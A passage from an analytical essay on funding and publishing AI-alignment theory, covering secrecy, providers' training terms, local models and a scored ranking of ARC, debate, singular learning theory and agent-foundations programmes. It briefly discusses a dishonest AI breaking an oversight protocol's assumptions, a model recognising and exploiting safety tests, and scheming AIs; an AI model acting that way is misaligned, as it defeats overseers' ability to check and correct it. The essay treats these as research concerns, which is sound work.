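But credit still affects who gets hired and funded, and people who expect to lose it change how they work. The mathematician Terence Tao, quoted in Live Science, worries that researchers now have an incentive to stop sharing promising directions. Racing to publish also makes papers worse. Buckmaster had wanted to spend weeks making the machine-written proofs readable, but he and Alpöge released rough versions under pressure, and he apologised for them.

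Early publication gives some protection against disputes over credit. Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had published their strategy, so both teams could credit them. Buckmaster and Alpöge had kept their improvements private until they could present them properly, and then had to argue about who knew what and when. OpenAI does recognise their priority on the Euler equations with an outside force.

A theorist who isn't ready to publish can post a hash of the draft, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Anyone who later receives the file can recompute the hash and confirm that the draft existed when the hash was posted. The hash doesn't show that the proof is correct. The theorist should post it without describing the problem, because a description would start a rumour.

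### What the providers' terms cover

*OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on content from business products or from the API, the interface that lets other software use its models. Axios gives the same rule for enterprise customers. It is unclear which kind of account Buckmaster had.

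University researchers have another choice. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes a programme that gives 100,000 people free access through 2027 and does not train on their data by default. Only degree-granting institutions with a high level of research activity are eligible, so a non-profit such as the Alignment Research Center would presumably need a business or API account.

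Anthropic changed its consumer terms in August 2025 to let it train on chats from personal accounts when the user allows this. The change did not apply to business accounts or the API. A theorist with a personal Claude account should therefore check that setting too.

The terms apply to each account separately, so one careless member can expose a whole group's work. The academic programme lets a researcher invite up to four collaborators, but only from the same institution. If a co-author at another institution pastes the draft into a personal account with training switched on, the first researcher's settings do not protect it.

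Thom did not switch off training until 29 June. Notebookcheck points out that this doesn't settle what happened to earlier chats, and that users cannot audit the setting. A provider that promises not to train on data may also still store it.

The terms also leave out how much a model might learn from one person's chats. Willison asks how likely it is that, if someone partly solves a Millennium Prize problem with ChatGPT, a later model trained on those chats will help somebody else finish first. The chance may be very small for a single conversation and larger for months of drafts. A theorist can't estimate that chance without knowing how the company selects and processes its training data.

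### Running a model locally

A theorist can avoid this exposure by downloading an open-weight model and running it on their own computers, so that no AI company sees the prompts. This also requires switching off web search, because search queries can reveal the idea. Large models need expensive hardware. Renting a server costs less at first but requires trusting its owner.

The best open-weight models are some months behind the best hosted ones. If the lag is six months, a theorist who insists on a local model may have to wait that long for a proof that a hosted model could find today. At the earlier rates for theory coming too late, 0.13 and 0.3 a year, the wait lowers the chance that the proof will still be useful by 6% and 14% respectively. For a lemma worth $100,000, the expected loss is about $6,000 to $14,000, so avoiding exposure has to be worth more than this to justify the wait.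 Avoiding exposure probably isn't worth that much for an ordinary lemma about debate, but it easily could be for a new way of predicting the results of large training runs.

Many jobs don't require the wait. A local model can look for strange examples that satisfy a definition, or translate a short Lean statement back into prose, and these jobs reveal the most about where a project is going. The theorist can then give a hosted prover only the hardest lemmas, with neutral names and no explanation of their purpose. An isolated inequality reveals much less about a research programme than a folder of drafts does. The drawback is that, without that explanation, the prover can't detect when the theorist has chosen the wrong lemma.

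### Closed and open research groups

In November 2018, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that did much of the early work on agent foundations, announced that it would keep most new results private unless someone explicitly decided to release them. Its leaders worried that a better understanding of minds could speed up progress in AI capabilities. They also wanted researchers to follow ideas without first judging whether each was safe to share or spending time explaining it to outsiders.

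In December 2020, MIRI said that the research push behind its secrecy policy had largely failed, and it later turned mainly to public communication and policy work. Secrecy may not have caused the failure, since most ambitious research programmes fail. But outsiders couldn't look for mistakes while the work was under way, and they still can't learn much from how it failed or tell whether secrecy kept something dangerous from AI developers.

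MIRI's public work has lasted better. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists the research the team wants to build on, all of it published, including logical induction, Cartesian frames and embedded agency. The list is biased evidence because private results could hardly appear on it, but it shows that publication lets a new group at another organisation continue the work after the original programme has ended.

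In 2024, Kosoy proposed a closed prover project that would keep its methods secret and protect its code. The project might offer the prover as a service, perhaps only to selected people and organisations. The main objection was that computing costs would push the project into a large company, where its ideas would spread.

The objection was strong when a group that wanted a good prover had to train one itself. Such a group could now start from an open-weight model and pay only to run it. Several alignment organisations could share one such service, which would store as little as possible and never train on their problems. This would give up some proving power but keep the most useful part of Kosoy's plan, which is control over who sees the questions. It would also produce no new training methods that could leak.

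Resolution has chosen the opposite default and plans to publish openly and quickly, subject to a dual-use review. This seems a better rule than MIRI's for most theory, because people have to justify keeping a result secret. But the review would miss the larger risk if it covered only papers, because Resolution also hopes to share its tools for automating research with similar organisations, and those tools could advance AI capabilities more than any single theorem. Gillen had this worry before joining, and expects Resolution to make the best use of existing AI systems without doing research that improves their general abilities.

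An alignment group may need to guard its computers closely even if it publishes nearly everything it proves on them. Resolution's founders expect that AI companies may refuse to share their strongest models with outside groups that can't keep those models secure.

### A procedure and two examples

A theorist can decide in this order:

1. Before showing the idea to a hosted model, apply the four-question test for whether it helps people build stronger AI. If it might, work locally until the answer is clearer.
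2. Check whether the result would help a model get past its overseers. If so, keep the working details out of public text.
3. Name the people who would have to use the result for it to make AI safer, and choose a form of release that reaches them.
4. Judge any software separately from the theorem.
5. Publish whatever raises no serious concern, with its Lean code. For the rest, set a date to reconsider and write down what would justify release.

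The theorist applies the test before first prompting a model, because they can't take a draft back from a company's servers, even if they delay publishing the paper.

Suppose a theorist proves that a cryptographic protocol for overseeing a single AI still works under a weaker assumption than the original paper used. The new paper comes with 900 lines of Lean and 15 lemmas. Nothing in it helps an engineer train a stronger model. A dishonest AI could learn from it which assumption to break, but it could learn much the same from the original paper. The people who need the result are developers considering the protocol and cryptographers who might find an error, and the theorist can't reach all of them privately. The 15 lemmas would add about 0.2% to a public collection the size of *Formal Conjectures*. The guarantee is just as good if somebody else publishes it first. The theorist should publish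 everything, and can use a hosted prover on a business account while preparing the paper.

Suppose the theorist finds a fast, accurate way to track the learning coefficient λ while a frontier model trains. By the four-question test, the method is useful for capabilities as well as safety, so the theorist should finish it on a local model and avoid hinting at it in talks.

Many of the people who could apply this method to safety are employed by companies that could also use it to build stronger models. Sharing it with a company's safety team may mean sharing it with the whole company. It would be better to start by showing it to two or three outside reviewers and a public body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, which could test it on open-weight models. If changes in λ reliably warn of bad behaviour, developers should get the method even if it also improves capabilities somewhat. If the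 changes aren't a reliable warning, the safety argument for releasing it is weak. The theorist should reconsider the decision after six months, or sooner if a company publishes something similar. Once a similar method is public, secrecy would protect very little, and publishing would at least let other people find mistakes.

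## Ranking a portfolio of theory programmes

A funder has to choose between whole programmes, each with its own mix of lemmas ready to be proved, missing concepts and results that might help AI developers. Suppose the funder has $10 million to spend over two years on the five programmes described at the start: ARC's explanations of neural networks, singular learning theory, debate, agent foundations and Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda. Proofs will take little of the money. Forty lemmas about debate would cost $440,000 at $11,000 each, the high end of the earlier estimate. Almost all the rest will pay for people and experiments.

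### ARC's bet on explanations

ARC is betting that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, and that computers can search for explanations of what neural networks do. *Returning to ARC* gives the example of someone who expects a search algorithm to solve 1% of random logic problems and finds that it solves 99%. Mathematicians and physicists often encounter surprises like this and have eventually explained nearly all of them. Nobody can yet explain a language model's behaviour in this way. If GPT-5.6 solves most problems of some simple kind, people can find its success rate only by running it.

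Christiano thinks the explanations very likely exist. But ARC wants to find them by the same kind of automatic search that trains networks, so it also needs a behaviour to be not much harder to explain than to produce. Christiano thinks that is less likely than not.

A question about prime factors shows how someone can estimate an average without relying on a sample. Each whole number gets the value +1 if it has an even number of prime factors, counting repeats, and −1 if it has an odd number. What is the average value of the numbers from 1 to 2³⁰ (about a billion)? Someone who checks 1,000 of them at random and finds 516 with +1 and 484 with −1 will estimate the average as 32/1,000, or 0.032.

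ARC would instead assume that each unchecked number is equally likely to be +1 or −1. The checked numbers then contribute 32 to the total and the rest contribute nothing on average, so the estimate is 32/2³⁰, or about 0.00000003. This is much closer to the true average, which is very nearly zero.

The sampler assumed that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. Testing a model on 1,000 prompts and concluding that it is safe relies on the same assumption, which a model that recognises tests could exploit. ARC's method also fails if its starting assumption is wrong, but ARC expects such a failure to have a structural reason that someone can find and add to the estimate.

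*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes how this could make a powerful model safe. Developers would record each new piece of structure as it forms in the model during training. An estimator would use these records to calculate, from the weights, how often the model would do something catastrophic. Developers would then train the model until that number was acceptably small.

ARC has good estimators only for random networks. The matching sampling principle is a conjecture that, for random networks of any design, an estimator that uses the weights can do at least as well on average as sampling. The researcher calls this work "extremely parallelizable" and suggests giving transformers to one academic and Turing machines to another.

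The later parts of the plan are much less developed. ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to find structure and use it, and the researcher writes that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". Handling real data has recently become a series of bounded technical questions, but ARC has spent little time on them, or lately on deciding which behaviour to reward. An optional but valuable part would detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reason, but nobody has yet stated a well-defined conjecture for it.

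### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

ARC put its work on random networks to a public test in 2026, with $150,000 in prizes. Entrants to the White-Box Estimation Challenge receive a random network's weights and estimate each output unit's average value over random inputs, using a limited amount of arithmetic. They can use any method, including sampling. The grader compares their estimates with averages from a very large sample, according to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC.

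ARC's own method tracks the average of each unit, how pairs of units vary together, and how lopsided the distribution is, passing these statistics through the network one layer at a time. Errors build up with depth, and the main round of Phase 1 used networks with 32 hidden layers of 256 units. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a survey of entrants' published methods, reports that the version with all three statistics gave a 46-fold gain at 4 layers but a 1.3-fold gain at 32, where it was also unstable.

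AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* reports that variations on sampling did best in Phase 1. Several teams replaced random inputs with 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere. The organisers then made the networks wider and shallower, with 16 layers of 1,024 units, so that methods like ARC's could compete better.

These methods did much better in Phase 2. *Everything we tried*, by the entrant 504aldo, describes an entry that used no sampling and ranked around tenth in September. 504aldo measured pure sampling as about 200 times worse on the same networks. The organisers chose a network shape that would favour this result, so a funder should not conclude that these methods beat sampling in general. But another entrant, jamesrahenry, found that sampling catches up at about 24 layers when the network is 64 units wide, and only beyond 48 layers when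 it is 1,024 units wide. This is encouraging for ARC because large language models are far wider than that, although they are also trained rather than random.

Language models did much of the work. After the warm-up round, Hilton wrote that many entries seemed to have had help from language models, but that ARC knew little about how much. According to jamesrahenry, by the end of Phase 1 nearly every new write-up disclosed that AI agents had run most of the experiments under a person's direction, and one 82-page report was by someone who had never opened a code editor. *Sampling-Free Estimation of Deep ReLU Activations* (Pepper, 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 as a co-author.

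Claude also wrote every line of 504aldo's estimator, which scored about 73 times better than one of ARC's example programs. 504aldo chose the directions, ran the experiments and decided what to submit. Nobody ran the contest without language models, so we can't tell from these disclosures how much the models sped up the work. But the disclosures do show that one person with an AI agent can now make progress on a problem close to the centre of ARC's programme, provided a computer can score the attempts.

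A team can score well without understanding why its method works. Two Phase 1 teams found that multiplying one kind of estimate by about 0.992 removed two thirds of its squared error, and nobody can derive the number. 504aldo found that one number per layer could replace most of a compute-heavy correction, and doesn't know why. If ARC is right, both regularities have explanations. Looking for them would test ARC's bet and would take few resources, since the networks are small, random and public.

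Some entrants also gamed the scores. For most of Phase 1, two entries had scores about a thousand times better than any published technique could explain, and the organisers eventually removed them. ARC also offers a separate prize for the method that most improves its understanding. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026) ask entrants to label any explanation from a language model that they haven't checked.

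### Scoring the five programmes

The scores below run from 1 to 5, and a higher score means a stronger reason to spend money now. They are illustrative, and someone who knows a programme well might reasonably change any of its scores by a point.

Debate gets 4 for readiness because its games are already precisely defined. ARC also gets 4, since a computer can check its estimators as automatically as it can check proofs. Singular learning theory gets 3. Resolution's AI agents have formalised one theorem it needs, but Levine's survey includes a problem that still lacks a definition. Kosoy's agenda gets 2. It has produced some mathematics, including the Infra-Bayes theory that Gillen wants to build on, but there is little public evidence that provers have helped with it. Agent foundations gets 1 because one researcher reports that language models have been little help with new ideas.

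The next column scores whether a programme already has the concepts it needs. Debate gets 4 because it still lacks a theory of which equilibria training can reach. Singular learning theory gets 3. Resolution thinks developers may be able to use it to decide when to intervene in training, but not which behaviour to aim for. ARC gets 2 because the later parts of its plan have gaps. Kosoy's agenda also gets 2 because its goal is an exact definition of "aligned", which it does not yet have. Agent foundations gets 1 because Gillen thinks people need to fundamentally change how they understand minds.

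A high dual-use score means that the results would help AI developers little. Agent foundations gets 4 because engineers could build nothing from the theorem about tests and deployment. Debate gets 3 because Resolution hopes it will provide training signal for models on the way to superintelligence, which could also make them more capable. ARC gets 3 because it wants to produce a better loss function, which would be a training method, but its present results are far from one. Kosoy's agenda gets 3 because a theory of learning is closer to training than decision theory is, though Kosoy has argued that theorems contribute little to AI progress. Singular learning theory gets 2 because a fast way to track the learning coefficient could help build better optimisers.

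Debate gets 5 because it would lose most from delay. Resolution aims to move developers towards training methods with guarantees, and persuading them will be harder once they have settled on something else. ARC gets 4 because Christiano sees it as a backup that people would need quickly if current methods failed. Singular learning theory also gets 4 because, according to Resolution, a better understanding of deep learning could improve the later stages of training soon. Agent foundations and Kosoy's agenda each get 3. Waiting wouldn't make their concepts much easier to find, but Gillen doubts that agent foundations will be very useful if superintelligence arrives soon, and the same probably applies to Kosoy's agenda.

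| Programme | Ready for a prover | Concepts in hand | Little help to AI developers | Loss from delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 16 |
| ARC | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Singular learning theory | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Kosoy's agenda | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

### What reverses the order

The order depends most on what the funder pays for. The table suits a funder paying for computing power, which is most useful where problems are already precise. A funder paying salaries might want the opposite, since people are most needed where AI helps least. If we reverse the scores in the two left-hand columns, so that 4 becomes 2 and 1 becomes 5, agent foundations comes first with 17, followed by Kosoy's agenda with 14 and ARC with 13. Debate and singular learning theory tie for last with 12. This ranking assumes that funded researchers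 can find the missing concepts, which is far from certain.

Smaller changes can also alter the ranking. If researchers showed that practical training doesn't reach the honest equilibria, debate would need a new concept and developers would have less use for its theorems. Lowering those two scores by two points each would give debate 12 and put ARC first. If ARC's estimators worked on trained networks, its scores might rise to 4 for concepts and 5 for delay, which would match debate's original total of 16.

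A funder who counts dual use three times gets 22 for debate, 19 for ARC, 17 for agent foundations and 16 for each of the others, which moves agent foundations from last to third. The table also partly double-counts, because a programme with good concepts usually has more problems ready for a prover. Without the concepts column, debate leads ARC by only one point.

A funder with $10 million could reasonably draw on both rankings. It could spend $1 million on proofs and computing power, mainly for debate and ARC. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, another $6 million would pay ten people for two years: three on debate, three at ARC, two on singular learning theory and two on agent foundations or Kosoy's agenda. The funder would hold the remaining $3 million until early results are in.

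### What organisations chose in 2026

The biggest new organisation in the field is pursuing most of these programmes at once. Resolution, originally called Sequent, brings together researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and Timaeus, a non-profit that applies singular learning theory to alignment. It aims to have 40 to 80 staff within two years. Its research areas include debate, singular learning theory, agent foundations and ARC's style of explanation.

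The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving granted Resolution $160 million six weeks after their first conversation. The base grant is $108 million, and the other $52 million, about a third of the total, is conditional on hiring and computing needs. These stated conditions concern whether Resolution can use the money, not its research results. This makes sense for a new organisation that needs to recruit quickly, but a funder would learn more from the same delay by making the conditional money depend on research results.

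Resolution argues for combining programmes mainly because partial success in one can fill a gap in another, a benefit the table leaves out. For example, learning theory might show which equilibria debate can reach in training, and debate might show what behaviour to aim for at the moments that singular learning theory identifies as important. If this is right, singular learning theory is worth more to a funder who also pays for debate than its third place suggests.

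Resolution also hired the kind of researchers that the table ranks last. This hiring is close to the reversed ranking, in which money for people goes where AI helps least. The agent foundations team is Gillen, Abram Demski, Sam Eisenstat, Scott Garrabrant and Kaarel Hänni. They joined partly to try using AI to speed up their research, but Gillen says it isn't clear how much this will help. Gillen had also worried that research on automation could improve AI capabilities and leave less time, and the team doesn't want joining to count as endorsing everything else at Resolution.

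Gillen ranks work to delay or stop the race to superintelligence above technical safety work in general. The earlier formula for theory coming too late gives this ranking some support. If the rate *h* is 0.3 a year, a four-year programme has a 30% chance of finishing while it still matters. If slower AI development lowered *h* to 0.13, the chance would be 59%. The programme's value could therefore almost double, if funding can bring about that delay. Christiano thinks delaying uncontrollable AI by four years would be very challenging, and less likely than not, even after dramatic evidence of danger.

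ARC is also investing in automation. It has advertised for an automation lead to build better tools and make sure that ARC is "automating ourselves as quickly as possible". But Christiano does not recommend that the whole field copy ARC. *Returning to ARC* says that the large majority of alignment work should build scientific understanding, with a little effort going to the most promising new methods.

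Yudhister Kumar puts the money in related organisations at $105–145 million, but a language model produced this estimate, so a funder should treat it as a rough guess. It can't include all of Resolution's grant, which is more than $145 million. The shortage may now be of people rather than money. Resolution says that a lack of experienced researchers to found new groups is one limit on spending, and it doesn't currently plan to train people early in their careers. A smaller funder could do more good by paying to train them. Hilton doubts that any of the theory groups has "exactly the right ideas yet", and hopes a newcomer will spot what they are all missing.

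### Whether proofs filter out false progress

Resolution argues that theory makes more automation possible. AI agents can produce far more research than people can read, and much of it will look better than it is. In purely experimental work, people can filter it only by running more experiments. Theory adds proofs, which catch different mistakes than experiments do. Resolution's founders write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments", and that even a rough proof is worth hundreds.

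Suppose agents propose 1,000 research ideas, of which 10 are good. Experiments pass 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones, leaving 9 good ideas and 99 bad ones. If a proof check then passes 90% of the remaining good ideas and 5% of the bad ones, about 8 good ideas and 5 bad ones survive. The share of good ideas rises from 8% to 62%, and people have 13 ideas to read instead of 108.

The calculation assumes that the two checks fail independently. Suppose that 40 of the bad ideas share a faulty definition of honesty, and people use it both to state the theorem and to score the experiment. All 40 then pass both checks. About 53 ideas survive, and only 15% of them are good.

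Resolution's founders call choosing good definitions possibly the hardest part of mathematics, and they are not confident that automation will work in time even if the AIs aren't scheming. Language models make mistakes, and some are very hard to catch when people rely on research taste to guide the work. Resolution points to *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis and colleagues, for a detailed discussion of such worries.

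In a small example from ARC's contest, 504aldo took the shortcut of using one number per layer. Another entrant tested this and found that the relationship behind it almost disappeared in the deeper layers. The two had measured different mathematical objects, and 504aldo's description had also confused statistics taken before a step in the network with those taken after it. The estimator had an excellent score despite this confusion, which a second person found by trying to reproduce the claim.

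The worry Resolution cites limits where its argument applies, but does not defeat it. Proofs should be a good filter in debate, where people largely agree on the definitions, and in work like ARC's estimators, where results can be independently checked against a large sample. They are a poor filter in agent foundations, because the main risk there is faulty definitions. An organisation that automates all of these areas should therefore spend proportionally more on human reviewers where fewer definitions are settled.

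Resolution can also use more independent checks. One team could write the definition and theorem while another designs the experiment from a plain-language description, without seeing the formal version. If the theorem and the experimental results disagree, there may be a specification gap. This takes more work than letting one agent do both, but the example above shows how much harm a shared mistake can do.

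### Early results that should move money

ARC should get more money if it can predict something about a small trained network with less compute than sampling needs. Success on random networks is weaker evidence, because the matching sampling principle could be true even if ARC can't understand structure. If ARC still doesn't fully understand one non-trivial example of structure after a year, a funder should spend the reserve elsewhere. This deadline is fair because Christiano thinks there is a good chance of recognising failure within 6–12 months.

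For debate, the most useful early result would come from training small models with a protocol that has a proven honest equilibrium. If the models reach that equilibrium from many starting points, the funder should pay for larger experiments. If they settle on dishonest strategies that the theorem doesn't rule out as outcomes of training, more lemmas about equilibria will help very little, and the money should go to learning theory instead.

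Researchers in singular learning theory should use changes in the learning coefficient to predict changes in behaviour before anyone looks for them, because finding a matching change afterwards is much easier and less convincing. Successful predictions would justify more funding and a stricter review of what to publish.

Agent foundations and Kosoy's agenda need a different test, because counting theorems would favour definitions that make theorems easy to prove. A funder could ask whether another team has used a concept from either programme to change an experiment or a training method. Resolution is well suited to checking this, since it expects deep ideas from ambitious programmes to have practical uses alongside existing methods. If nobody has used any of the concepts after two years, that would be weak evidence against the work and a reason to keep it small rather than end it.

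A funder can measure how well automation is working by having outside experts carefully check 20 randomly chosen machine-assisted results each quarter and record the errors. If most errors are in proofs, better provers and more computing power should help. If most are in definitions or in the choice of question, the funder should move money from computing power to experienced researchers.
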